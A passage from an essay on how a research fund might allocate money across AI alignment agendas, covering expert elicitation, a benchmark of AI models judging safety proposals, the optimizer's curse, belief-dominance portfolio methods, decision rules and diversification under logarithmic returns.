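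That result probably exaggerates the problem, because NIH had eventually funded all the applications, so the sample had no poor ones for reviewers to agree on. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that reviewers' agreement can look close to zero among the best applications even when they agree moderately well over the full range. But a fund usually chooses among the best options too, because by the time it has merged a long list into five plausible programmes, it has removed the ones that experts would have agreed to reject.

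#### TASTE

TASTE is a test of whether AI models can make such judgements about alignment research. Baig and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. They collected 93 research proposals that people had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have inspired them. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then in pairs.
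3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals on which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs.

Other researchers' scores matched the preferred choice in an estimated 77 percent of pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched it in 60 percent, up from 48 percent when it had less time to reason. The other models did no better than chance, within the margin of error. Some of the models' errors came from the order of the proposals and from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions told them not to.

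The human figure is much higher than the 53 percent for ordinary first judgements because it applies to pairs of proposals selected because one researcher saw a clear difference. In the comments on *Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, the forum post about the test, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their answers. One of the post's writers agreed that a fairer conclusion might compare models with pairs of researchers after discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is hardly enough for a considered opinion.

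Nobody has carried out the proposed projects and seen which turned out better, so a model could match all the researchers' labels and still repeat their mistakes. For now, the test mainly shows that models can't predict what researchers will prefer.

The weakest model scored about 41 percent, below the 50 percent that random guessing would average, but chance could explain the difference. If the 92 pairs were independent, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of attempts. The actual range is wider because many pairs share a proposal.

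#### Where models do better

Models are much better at research judgements that an experiment can check. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight fixed problems in AI research. The models designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models drew conclusions and tried again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power to match the best human attempt (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

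Sherburn's test doesn't cover choosing a problem, which is a separate skill. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 resulting proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. A whole field can pursue the wrong idea, so a model could match the next year's papers without having good judgement.

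A fund can use AI models to check whether a proposed experiment would answer its question, but not to choose between theory and interpretability. It could also use them to look for errors that people make when tired, such as misreading a proposal.

### Surveys and relative values

The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues reached many more people than a workshop could, and it can show a funder which areas to look at. Its ratings can't be used as portfolio scores, because they don't correspond to any particular reduction in risk and don't distinguish between future scenarios.

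Sempere (2022) tried a smaller and more quantitative method in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. Six researchers estimated the relative value of the foundation's nine largest AI safety grants from 2018. An expert who has no idea how much a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe may still feel able to say that it did three times as much good as another.

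Comparisons also let the analyst check for consistency. If an expert values grant A at three times B, and B at four times C, then A should be worth twelve times C. An expert who says five has to revise at least one of the three estimates. Sempere recommends the method for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but not for important decisions, which should rest on an explicit model of how each grant would have its effect.

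Comparisons alone would give the fund only ratios, so at least one programme in each scenario needs a direct estimate in points to set the scale for the others. Ratios also don't work when a score is zero, as N's is in S1, or negative, as P's could be if better training methods bring powerful systems sooner.

### Why alignment is an especially hard case

#### Experts rate their own field

The people who know most about debate may rate it lower than other experts would, even though their jobs usually depend on it. The best evidence from another field is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), a study that randomly assigned reviewers to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

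Those reviewers were judging other people's proposals, though, and had no salary at stake. An alignment researcher may judge a rival's project harshly but still be generous about the agenda they share. The fund could ask specialists for the chance of a result in their own area, and ask people at AI companies for the chance of adoption. It should record who works on what, and compare insiders' scores with outsiders'. If the gap is large, the fund could ask each group what it knows that the other doesn't.

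#### Few agendas have finished

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers. Nobody can say which alignment agendas prevented a catastrophe, so we can't check whether the claims an expert gave a 60 percent chance turned out to be true 60 percent of the time.

The fund could test experts on smaller questions that will soon have answers, such as what unpublished experiments will find, or which of several training methods will most reduce deception on the kind of benchmark that Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents. This would expose the most overconfident people. But an expert who predicts next month's experiment well may be no better than others at judging whether a proof will matter in 2038. *Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* notes the same uncertainty about models, whose judgement in measurable research may not carry over to research that is hard to verify. A cautious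 fund would use the experts' scores to remove those with very poor calibration and weight the rest equally.

#### Experts share sources

Alignment is a small field in which many people read the same posts and work in the same few offices. All ten of TASTE's researchers came from a single fellowship programme and a single research centre. An error in one influential essay can mislead all of them in the same direction.

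The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose each expert's score has a typical error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average of $n$ experts is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each expert's estimate has an error of 10 points and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of four experts has an error of 5 points, and the average of 100 has an error of 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, those averages have errors of 7.9 and 7.1 points, so asking another 96 people reduces the error by only 0.8 points. The fund would gain more from one expert who has good reasons to disagree with the field's usual assumptions.

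#### Vague success hides disagreement

Suppose ten experts all say that interpretability has a 70 percent chance of success. Some mean that a probe will catch most known kinds of deception in today's models. Others mean that researchers will be able to explain everything a model does. The average of 70 percent looks like a consensus, but the two groups would fund different projects. TASTE suggests that a fund should also expect real disagreements. In 23 percent of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in another 21 percent they weighed qualities such as importance and tractability differently. A clearer question can't remove these disagreements, but it can show the fund which kind it has. Further experiments could help with disagreements about the facts, while how to weigh the qualities depends on the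 fund's own objectives.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even if experts are unbiased, a funder who picks the highest-scoring agendas should expect them to turn out worse than their scores suggest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It arises because picking the top scores favours agendas whose errors happened to be favourable, as well as agendas that are good.

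Suppose ten agendas are all worth exactly 50 points, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Some scores will be above 50 and some below. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top score averages

$$50 + 1.54 \times 10 \approx 65$$

The funder expects 65 and gets 50. Picking several doesn't fix this. The top three scores average about 61, so the funder would expect about 182 points in total and get 150.

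This might matter in TASTE's comparison of models. If 19 models had guessed randomly and independently on the 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60 percent on average, the same as Fable 5. The models answered the same questions, so their errors are probably related, which lowers that figure. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning in two versions of the test. It may well do better than chance, but 60 percent is likely too high an estimate of its accuracy.

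#### Correcting the scores

The remedy is to move every score towards the average, and to move it further when the scores are less reliable. Let $\mu$ be the average value of agendas of this kind, $\tau$ the standard deviation of their true values, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of an agenda's value after a score of $s$ is

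$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(s - \mu)$$

Suppose the average is 50, the true spread is 5 and the error is 10. A score of 80 should then be read as

$$50 + \frac{25}{25 + 100} \times 30 = 56$$

When a score of 80 is adjusted for error, only a fifth of its 30-point lead over the average remains. The reduction is this large because agendas actually worth 80 would be six standard deviations above the average, and errors that produce such a score are much more common.

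Adding experts reduces the correction only if they bring new information. With four independent experts, the error falls to 5 and the 80 is corrected to 65. If the four experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 is corrected to about 59.

The fund can estimate the true spread from the scores. If several people score each agenda, the differences between their scores for the same agenda show roughly how large the errors are. The variance of the scores is the true variance plus the error variance, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 11.2 and the errors have one of 10, the true standard deviation is about 5 ($11.2^2 - 10^2 \approx 25$). Errors that all the experts share don't make their scores differ, so this method tends to correct too little.

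If every agenda has the same average, spread and error, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, but it still helps the fund estimate how much the top agenda is likely to achieve and whether a cheaper option would do nearly as well. The ranking can change when some scores are less reliable than others. The top area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey was placed there by only a handful of ratings, so its score should move further towards the average than the score of an area with twenty.

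#### When the correction is unfair to new work

Experts know less about new agendas, so their scores for these agendas contain larger errors and shrink more toward the average. For example, a familiar agenda might have a score of 60 with an error of 5, and a new one a score of 80 with an error of 20, where the average is 50 for both.

| Agenda | Score | Error | True spread | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
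| Familiar | 60 | 5 | 5 | 55.0 |
| Novel, assuming the same spread | 80 | 20 | 5 | 51.8 |
| Novel, assuming a wider spread | 80 | 20 | 15 | 60.8 |

If new agendas vary in value about as much as old ones, the correction correctly favors the familiar agenda. But new agendas may vary much more, with many failures and a few that are worth far more than any established agenda. If their true spread is 15, the novel agenda is the better choice. The correction is unfair when it applies the spread of established agendas to work that doesn't resemble them.

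Assuming a normal distribution can also make the correction too large. If a few agendas are worth ten times the average, a very high score is more likely to be accurate than the formula implies, and the correction would excessively lower the scores of the agendas a funder most wants to find.

Reviewers may also have marked down new work already. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, highly novel proposals got lower scores, and shrinking those scores further would penalise novelty twice. TASTE's researchers seem to have favoured novelty instead. Baig and colleagues had five models rate the proposals for novelty, and the researchers tended to prefer those rated more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. A fund should check whether its own experts favour or penalise novelty before it decides how much to shrink their scores.

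In the running example, N is the programme most at risk of unfair treatment, because new architectures have a short record and few specialists. The fund should base N's average and spread on other attempts to replace an established technology, most of which failed, and not on incremental research like P. It should also correct the scores separately in each scenario, because a programme that is average in S1 may be excellent in S3. The fifteen scores in the example represent corrected scores.

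## Comparing whole portfolios when the futures disagree

The fund can pay for three of its five programmes, which gives ten possible portfolios. Adding up the programmes' scores in each portfolio shows that most of the ten are poor choices in every scenario.

| Portfolio | S1: soon and easy | S2: soon and hard | S3: late and hard | Portfolio that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIO | 105 | 75 | 65 | None |
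| PIT | 85 | 60 | 80 | None |
| IOT | 60 | 80 | 105 | None |
| POT | 80 | 55 | 80 | PIT |
| PIN | 80 | 50 | 55 | PIO |
| PON | 75 | 45 | 55 | PIO |
| PTN | 55 | 30 | 70 | PIT |
| ION | 55 | 70 | 80 | IOT |
| ITN | 35 | 55 | 95 | IOT |
| OTN | 30 | 50 | 95 | IOT |

The fund would be wrong to buy PIN, for example, because PIO costs the same and does more good in every scenario. POT is a closer case because it ties with PIT in S3, but it scores 5 points lower in S1 and S2, so it is never the better choice. We can rule out seven portfolios this way without estimating how likely each scenario is.

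### Dominance across beliefs

Baker and colleagues call this kind of comparison belief dominance. Let $V(x, f)$ be the expected value of portfolio $x$ if belief $f$ is right, and let $\Phi$ be the set of beliefs that the funder takes seriously. Portfolio $x$ dominates portfolio $y$ if

$$V(x, f) \ge V(y, f) \text{ for every } f \text{ in } \Phi$$

and $x$ is strictly better under at least one of them.

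In the fund's case, a belief assigns a probability to each of the three scenarios, and a portfolio's expected value is the average of its three scores weighted by those probabilities. If one portfolio scores at least as well as another in every scenario, its expected value is at least as high under any probabilities, so the fund could compare the columns of the table one at a time. Similarly, a portfolio that is better under each expert's belief is also better under every weighted average of their beliefs.

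Suppose the fund consults two experts. Expert A gives powerful systems an 80 percent chance of coming soon, split evenly between S1 and S2. Expert B gives them a 20 percent chance of coming soon, also split evenly.

| Portfolio | Expected score, expert A | Expected score, expert B |
|---|---|---|
| PIO | 85 | 70 |
| PIT | 74 | 78.5 |
| IOT | 77 | 98 |

IOT now beats PIT under both beliefs, so only PIO and IOT remain. The two experts disagree strongly about timelines, but both should want the fund to buy I and O. The only open question is whether the last 20 million dollars should go to P or T.

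### Core, borderline and exterior agendas

Sorting the agendas in this way takes one more definition. Let $X_{ND}$ be the set of non-dominated portfolios, and let $x_i$ be 1 if portfolio $x$ includes agenda $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{core} = \{i : x_i = 1 \text{ for all } x \in X_{ND}\}$$

$$\text{exterior} = \{i : x_i = 0 \text{ for all } x \in X_{ND}\}$$

and every other agenda is borderline. If the fund rules out no beliefs at all, the survivors are PIO, PIT and IOT. Programme I is in all three, so it is core. N is in none, so it is exterior, and P, O and T are borderline. The fund could approve I and turn down N tomorrow, because any portfolio that left out I or included N would be a dominated one.

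The idea comes from Robust Portfolio Modeling, which Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007) developed for a slightly different problem in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*. In their problem, the weights of the criteria and the scores of the projects were uncertain. *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation* (Liesiö, 2008) explains that a company can state that a unit of profit is worth more than a unit of market share without saying how much more. It can also give a project's score as a range, such as 50 to 60. The analyst then keeps every portfolio that no other portfolio beats across all the permitted weights and scores. The method also gives each borderline project a core index, which is the share of surviving portfolios that contain it, to show how close the project is to the core. P, O and T each have a core index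 of two-thirds.

*Scenario-based portfolio selection of investment projects with incomplete probability and utility information* (Liesiö and Salo, 2012) extended the method to scenarios. A decision maker can say that one scenario is more likely than another without giving exact probabilities, and can describe their attitude to risk just as loosely. Baker and colleagues then applied the same sorting to whole probability distributions from experts. These distributions can change depending on what the funder supports.

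#### What happens when beliefs change

Core and exterior agendas keep their status when the set of beliefs shrinks. With fewer beliefs, a portfolio has fewer tests to pass to dominate another, so more portfolios drop out and none comes back. An agenda that was in every surviving portfolio is therefore in all those that remain. When the fund narrowed its beliefs to those of experts A and B, portfolio PIT dropped out. Agenda I stayed core, N stayed exterior, and O moved from borderline to core.

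Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues (2018) prove this result in *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies*, but note that it can fail if the new beliefs all lie on the edge of the old set. This would happen if the fund became certain of S3. PIT and POT tie in that scenario, so PIT would no longer be a reason to reject POT, though IOT would still beat both. Vilkkumaa and colleagues recommend starting with loose statements about probabilities and tightening them only if the results are too vague to act on.

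Adding another expert's belief can change which programmes count as core. Suppose a third expert, C, thinks alignment will probably be easy, and gives S1 a probability of 60 percent and the other two scenarios 20 percent each. Under C's belief, PIT is worth 79 points and IOT only 73. PIT also beats PIO under expert B's belief, so no single portfolio beats PIT under every belief. PIT therefore survives again, and O drops back to borderline. A fund that calls a programme core should record whose beliefs it counted.

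### The energy study

Baker and colleagues tried the method on public research spending for five low-carbon technologies: solar power, nuclear power, carbon capture, liquid biofuels and electricity from biomass. A government could fund each at a low, middle or high level, which gives $3^5 = 243$ portfolios. The three beliefs came from the elicitation teams at Harvard, FEEM and the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass).

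The goal was to hold global warming to about 2°C at the lowest total cost. To estimate that cost, the study used GCAM, a model of the energy system, the economy and the climate, in four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 random combinations of future technology costs and efficiencies.
2. Run GCAM once on each combination to find the cost of meeting the target.
3. For each portfolio and each team, work out how likely each of the 1,000 outcomes would be. An outcome with cheap solar power, for instance, should get more weight if the portfolio includes a lot of solar research.
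4. Average the costs with those weights, and add the cost of the research.

In symbols, the expected cost of portfolio $x$ under team $\tau$'s belief is

$$H(x, \tau) = \sum_{l=1}^{1000} f_\tau(z_l \mid x)\, C(z_l) + 4B(x)$$

where $z_l$ is one of the outcomes, $f_\tau(z_l \mid x)$ is its probability, $C(z_l)$ is the cost of meeting the target and $B(x)$ is the research budget. The 4 reflects an assumption that a dollar of research costs society more than a dollar. Reweighting the same 1,000 runs let the study cover all 729 combinations of portfolio and team without running the model again.

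Thirteen of the 243 portfolios survived. All thirteen gave bioelectricity high funding, so that option was core. None funded nuclear power at the lowest level, so low nuclear funding was exterior. The teams disagreed most about solar power and biofuels. A government whose advisers can't agree could go ahead with bioelectricity while they continue to debate solar.

Only ten portfolios survive under the published costs. Under all three beliefs, portfolio 1 is cheaper than 6, 2 is cheaper than 8, and 12 is cheaper than 7. The extra three, portfolios 6, 7 and 8, probably come from *Finding Common Ground When Experts Disagree* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2017), an earlier version of the study with a fourth belief made by combining the other three and smoothing the result. All three survive under that fourth belief, though one does so by only $1 billion in about $21,000 billion, which is far too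 small to mean anything. Removing them doesn't change the findings about bioelectricity and nuclear power.

The findings also rest on one climate model, GCAM, and one target. Baker and colleagues say that GCAM favours nuclear power more than most such models do, and they expect other models to rank the portfolios differently. The Harvard team had not separated bioelectricity from biofuels, so the study assumed an even split of the money between them, which makes the strongest result a little less secure. The study also treated each team as holding a single belief, although experts within each team disagreed. If it had counted every expert separately, more portfolios might have remained. Baker and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems the right way to read it.

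### Choosing one survivor

A funder still has to buy one portfolio, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so. If $v_s(x)$ is the score of portfolio $x$ in scenario $s$, and $p_s$ is the probability of that scenario, the three best-known rules are

$$\text{Expected value:} \quad \max_x \sum_s p_s v_s(x)$$

$$\text{Maximin:} \quad \max_x \min_s v_s(x)$$

$$\text{Minimax regret:} \quad \min_x \max_s \left[\max_y v_s(y) - v_s(x)\right]$$

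The best portfolio is the one with the highest weighted average under expected value, the best worst case under maximin, and the smallest maximum regret under minimax regret. The table applies all three rules to the fund's three surviving portfolios and to POT, using equal probabilities for the expected value.

| Portfolio | Expected value | Worst case | Regret in S1, S2, S3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
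| PIO | **81.7** | **65** | 0, 5, 40 | 40 |
| PIT | 75.0 | 60 | 20, 20, 25 | **25** |
| IOT | **81.7** | 60 | 45, 0, 0 | 45 |
| POT | 71.7 | 55 | 25, 25, 25 | **25** |

Each of the three surviving portfolios wins or ties under some rule, so the fund can't avoid asking which rule it believes in.

#### Expected value

Equal probabilities give "soon" two-thirds of the weight, and the choice between PIO and IOT depends on how the weight is divided. PIO has the higher expected value when

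$$45p_1 > 5p_2 + 40p_3$$

With probabilities of 30 percent for S1, 30 percent for S2 and 40 percent for S3, IOT already wins by 4 points.

The tie is also fragile in another way. The fund has not yet adjusted P's score for the chance that better training methods bring powerful systems sooner, and subtracting a single point would put IOT ahead. Vilkkumaa and colleagues build such effects into the scenario probabilities themselves. They worked with a group of Nordic steel and engineering companies that were choosing among 23 possible actions. When the analysis ignored the effect of the companies' own actions on which future arrived, finding partners was a core action in portfolios of 7 to 15 actions. When the analysis included it, finding partners was only borderline. (*A Framework for Selecting Action Portfolios with Incomplete and Action-Dependent Scenario Probabilities* takes this approach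 further and reports its use at the payments unit of Nordea, a large Nordic bank.)

#### Maximin

Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ranks portfolios only by their lowest scores. Here that favours PIO, whose lowest score is 65. PIO would still win if its score in S1 fell from 105 to 66, and ignoring a loss that large is hard to defend.

The maximin choice also depends on whether the fund measures the good its grants do or the risk of catastrophe that remains after them. A low score means that the fund did little good, which isn't the same as a bad outcome. The highest remaining risk is 33.5 percent for PIO (in S3), 34 percent for PIT (in S2) and 32 percent for IOT (in S2), so IOT is the maximin choice by that measure. Expected value and regret rank the portfolios the same way under either measure, because subtracting every score from a fixed starting risk leaves the differences between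 portfolios within each scenario unchanged.

#### Minimax regret

Minimax regret suits a funder who expects others to ask later why it didn't choose a better portfolio. PIT is never more than 25 points behind the best portfolio, whereas PIO could be 40 behind and IOT 45.

POT has the same largest regret as PIT, although PIT is at least as good in every scenario. This can happen because minimax regret depends only on each portfolio's largest regret. Baker and colleagues prove that maximin and minimax regret always have at least one non-dominated choice, but that dominated portfolios can tie with it. Discarding dominated portfolios first solves this problem. An expected-value choice can't be dominated if every belief gets some weight.

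A portfolio's regret also depends on which other portfolios it is compared with. If the fund couldn't choose PIO, IOT's largest regret would fall from 45 to 25 and IOT would tie with PIT, even though neither portfolio had changed.

There is a stronger objection to PIT. No set of probabilities makes it the best choice. To see why, imagine that the fund draws lots, with a 60 percent chance of buying PIO and a 40 percent chance of buying IOT. Its average scores would be

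$$0.6 \times (105, 75, 65) + 0.4 \times (60, 80, 105) = (87, 77, 81)$$

PIT scores 85, 60 and 80, so the lottery beats it in every scenario. At least one of PIO and IOT therefore has a higher expected value than PIT, whatever the probabilities. PIT comes closest, within 1.5 points, if S2 is impossible and the other two scenarios are about equally likely. If all three are equally likely, choosing PIT to avoid ever being very wrong gives up 6.7 points of expected value, or about two-thirds of a percentage point of risk.

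#### What the rules chose in the energy study

The same rules favored different portfolios in the energy study. The costs below are in trillions of dollars, and all six portfolios have high funding for bioelectricity.

| Portfolio | Research per year | Cost: Harvard | Cost: FEEM | Cost: UMass | Rule that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47 million | 22.7 | 25.4 | 15.1 | Expected cost under UMass's belief |
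| 2 | $59 million | 21.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 | Expected cost with equal weights |
| 4 | $75 million | 21.7 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 70% weight on the worst case, 30% on the best |
| 5 | $78 million | 21.5 | 24.2 | 16.2 | Minimax regret |
| 12 | $239 million | 21.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 | Maximin; expected cost under Harvard's or FEEM's belief |
| 13 | $398 million | 21.6 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 80% weight on the worst case, 20% on the best |

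Portfolio 2 is the best choice when the three teams get equal weight, but it is no team's favourite. An analyst who looked only for each team's favourite would have found portfolios 1 and 12 and missed portfolio 2.

Maximin leads to portfolio 12 because it does best under FEEM's belief, which is the most pessimistic about costs. If UMass is right, portfolio 12 costs 4.9 trillion dollars more than the cheapest portfolio. Portfolio 5, the minimax regret choice, never costs over 1.4 trillion more than the cheapest. Baker and colleagues also tried a rule that penalises disagreement between beliefs. As the penalty grows, the choice moves from portfolio 2 through 4, 5 and 13 to 12.

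They then ranked the thirteen portfolios under about 5,150 ways of weighting the three teams. Portfolio 2 came first or second half the time, though it sometimes fell to tenth, and portfolio 12 was among the three worst half the time. Portfolios 6 to 10 never ranked first. Portfolios 6 to 8 shouldn't have been among the thirteen, but 9 and 10 are in the same position as PIT. Portfolio 10 was in the top three almost as often as portfolio 2, so a committee whose members each had a different favourite could reasonably settle on it, but an individual who had made up their mind about the probabilities would always have a better choice.

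### Whether to settle on one set of probabilities

Many decision theorists would tell the fund to skip all this, agree on one set of probabilities, and choose the portfolio with the highest expected value. Their argument rests on John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage's axioms of consistent choice, which imply that anyone who follows them acts as if maximising expected utility.

The fund can't really avoid probabilities. If it buys PIO instead of IOT to do the most good, it is acting as if $45p_1$ is larger than $5p_2 + 40p_3$, whether or not it says so. Vilkkumaa and colleagues cite earlier work on scenarios for the same point, that methods which avoid likelihoods still contain hidden judgements about them. A fund that keeps its judgements hidden could easily buy P this year as if alignment were easy and T next year as if it were hard, ending up with a worse combination than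 either belief would justify.

The argument is especially strong for this fund because its scores measure reductions in the probability of a single event. A 50 percent chance of cutting that probability by 10 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 5 points, the same as a certain cut of 5. So the fund doesn't have the usual reason to prefer a safe middle option like PIT, as a company might if a fair bet could bankrupt it.

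The reply is that a divided panel doesn't satisfy one of the axioms, completeness, which requires the decision maker to be able to rank any two options. Experts A and B can each rank PIO and IOT, but they do so in opposite orders, and averaging their probabilities doesn't settle who is right. Belief dominance doesn't require completeness. Baker and colleagues report a proof by Stoye that expected utility, maximin and minimax regret each add completeness to the axioms behind dominance and drop a different axiom to accommodate it. If so, a funder who wants a complete ranking has to give up one of the other axioms, and people can reasonably disagree about which.

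The objection seems right about the final choice but not about the steps before it. An expected-value maximiser can safely discard dominated portfolios, since the portfolio they want is always among those left. Discarding them also shows the panel how little it has to agree on. Experts A and B only need to decide which side of the line between PIO and IOT they are on. They don't need a common estimate of when powerful systems will arrive, and many pairs of experts who disagree about dates would be on the same side.

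After that, the fund should choose by expected value, using the most defensible probabilities it has and showing how much they would have to change to alter the choice. It might still choose PIT to keep a divided board together. That can be a good reason, but the board should know that choosing PIT slightly increases the risk of catastrophe.

### How the result goes wrong

#### Too many survivors

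If the set of beliefs is large, so many portfolios can survive that the method hardly helps. Baker and colleagues warn that with very different beliefs, every option could end up borderline. The steel companies had a mild version of this problem. With a limit of eight actions, they had about 880,000 possible portfolios, and the analysis cut these to 26, which is still a lot to discuss in a meeting. The companies looked at which actions appeared most often among the 26, then applied maximin and minimax regret, which happened to lead to the same portfolio. Their managers planned to start on the core actions immediately and make small investments in the borderline ones.

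The fund's result looks clear-cut only because the fund treats its scores as exact. I and O tie at 30 in S3. If O's score there were 31, a tenth of a percentage point higher, POT would beat PIT in that scenario and survive. I would then no longer be core, and the fund would lose its only certain purchase.

If each of the fifteen scores could be off by 5 points in either direction, an optimistic margin for experts' guesses, POT and ION survive alongside PIO, PIT and IOT. POT leaves out I and ION includes N, so all five programmes are borderline.

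Fliedner and Liesiö (2016) recognise in *Adjustable robustness for multi-attribute project portfolio selection* that the original method can be too cautious in this way. For example, ION beats IOT only if the fund has both overrated T and underrated N in S1, by more than 5 points in total. They therefore limit how many scores can differ from their most likely values at once. If only one of the fund's scores can be wrong, ION drops out and N is exterior again. I stays borderline, because a single error is enough to put POT ahead of PIT in S3. This compromise is sensible when errors are independent, but less so when the experts share sources and tend to be wrong together.

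#### A missing scenario

A portfolio can also look robust because the analyst left out the future in which it fails. Vilkkumaa and colleagues assume that exactly one of their scenarios will come true, and their recommendations hold only under that assumption. They also cite evidence that planning teams and executives are drawn to scenarios they like and may dismiss plausible ones they don't. An alignment funder could do this without noticing. For example, a panel of mostly interpretability researchers might struggle to take seriously a future in which nobody can interpret the systems that matter.

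The fund has a future like that in reserve. It set aside the snapshot of 2029, in which powerful systems come soon but work on unfamiliar principles, because the combination seemed unlikely. Suppose that in this future P and I score only 5 points each, because methods built for today's models no longer work well. O and T score 15 each. N scores 10, since developers are already changing their designs and might adopt a safer one. (These scores are invented too.)

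With the snapshot included, OTN survives because it scores 40 in that future, more than any other portfolio. POT also survives, because it scores 35 and PIT scores only 25. The fund now has five surviving portfolios, and every programme is again borderline. Programme I had been core and programme N exterior partly because the fund had left this future out.

Leaving the snapshot out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. It is better to include an unlikely scenario and cap its probability. If the fund assumes only that the snapshot is less likely than not, IOT beats OTN under every belief within that limit, and N is exterior again. I remains borderline, because POT still ties with PIT in S3 and beats it in the snapshot. But a portfolio without I can have the highest expected value only if the snapshot has a probability of at least 42 percent, so a fund that thinks it much less likely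 than that can still buy I first.

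## How far to spread the money

Funders have three separate reasons to spread money over several agendas. Extra money usually does less good as an agenda grows (diminishing returns), nobody knows which future will arrive (hedging), and a technique that people rely on may fail (backup). People often call all three "diversification", but they can lead to different portfolios.

For the fund in the running example, hedging is the weakest reason to split its money. Suppose a quick programme scores 40 points if powerful systems come soon and nothing if they come late, while a slow programme does the opposite. Half the money buys half the points. A funder who gives "soon" a probability of 60 percent expects 24 points from funding the quick programme alone and 20 from an even split. The split guarantees 20 points in either future but lowers the expected score by 4. The fund has little reason to accept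 that loss, since a grant that achieves nothing can't bankrupt it. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) makes the same point about Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded.

### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns are reason enough to spread money, even for a funder that doesn't mind risk. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that the benefits of a research field tend to grow with the logarithm of its funding, so each doubling adds about the same amount. For example, a field might have 30 equally valuable problems, of which ten cost 1 unit each to solve, ten cost 10 and ten cost 100. The first 10 units of funding would then achieve as much as the next 100, and as much as the 1,000 after that.

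The argument assumes that the difficulty of the problems varies enormously, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery outweighs the rest. *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), a companion post, finds support in data on drug approvals and on how costs fall with experience. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Several alignment agendas are new, and one breakthrough could outweigh everything else in an agenda, so the rule is only a first approximation here.

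The best split follows from a short calculation. Let agenda $i$ with funding $x_i$ be worth $a_{is} \ln x_i$ in scenario $s$, where $a_{is}$ measures how useful the agenda is in that scenario. With scenario probabilities $p_s$, its expected value is

$$A_i \ln x_i, \quad \text{where } A_i = \sum_s p_s a_{is}$$

The next dollar given to the agenda adds $A_i / x_i$. If that figure is higher for one agenda than for another, the funder should move money towards it. The funder can stop when the figures are equal, and with a budget of $B$ this happens at

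$$x_i = B \, \frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}$$

Each agenda's share of the money is proportional to its expected coefficient. The scenarios affect the split only through that average, so an agenda gets no extra money for doing well in a future where the others do badly.

Of the two experts from the previous section, expert A gives powerful systems an 80 percent chance of coming soon, and expert B gives them 20 percent. Suppose the fund could give its programmes any amount, nobody else funded them, and the programmes' scores were proportional to these coefficients. The experts would then divide the 60 million dollars as follows.

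| Programme | Expert A (million dollars) | Expert B (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| P: post-training methods | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| I: interpretability-based monitoring | 17.8 | 14.7 |
| O: scalable oversight | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| T: theory with guarantees | 9.4 | 18.3 |
| N: new architectures | 3.3 | 8.0 |

Both experts fund every agenda, including N, which the comparison of whole portfolios had excluded. They nearly agree on funding for I and O. Their disagreement about timelines moves about 9 million dollars between P and T, whereas a choice between whole programmes would move all 20 million.

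Other funders change the answer because the formula applies to an agenda's total funding. Suppose two agendas have equal coefficients, and others already give 100 million dollars to one and 20 million to the other. The fund should give its whole 60 million to the smaller one, which would still have only 80 million. A small fund can therefore make the field more diversified by concentrating its own money. This is another reason to doubt a grant to P, which most of the industry already pays for.

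*Climate change and optimal energy technology R&D policy* (Baker and Solak, 2011) combined experts' probabilities for energy technologies with an economic model. Under a fixed budget, the best research portfolio was highly diversified, and its composition hardly depended on how risky climate damages were. That risk did affect how much to spend in total. This suggests that the diversification was not mainly a hedge against severe damages. The finding may not carry over to alignment, because energy technologies complement one another in ways that alignment agendas may not.

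### When small grants achieve nothing

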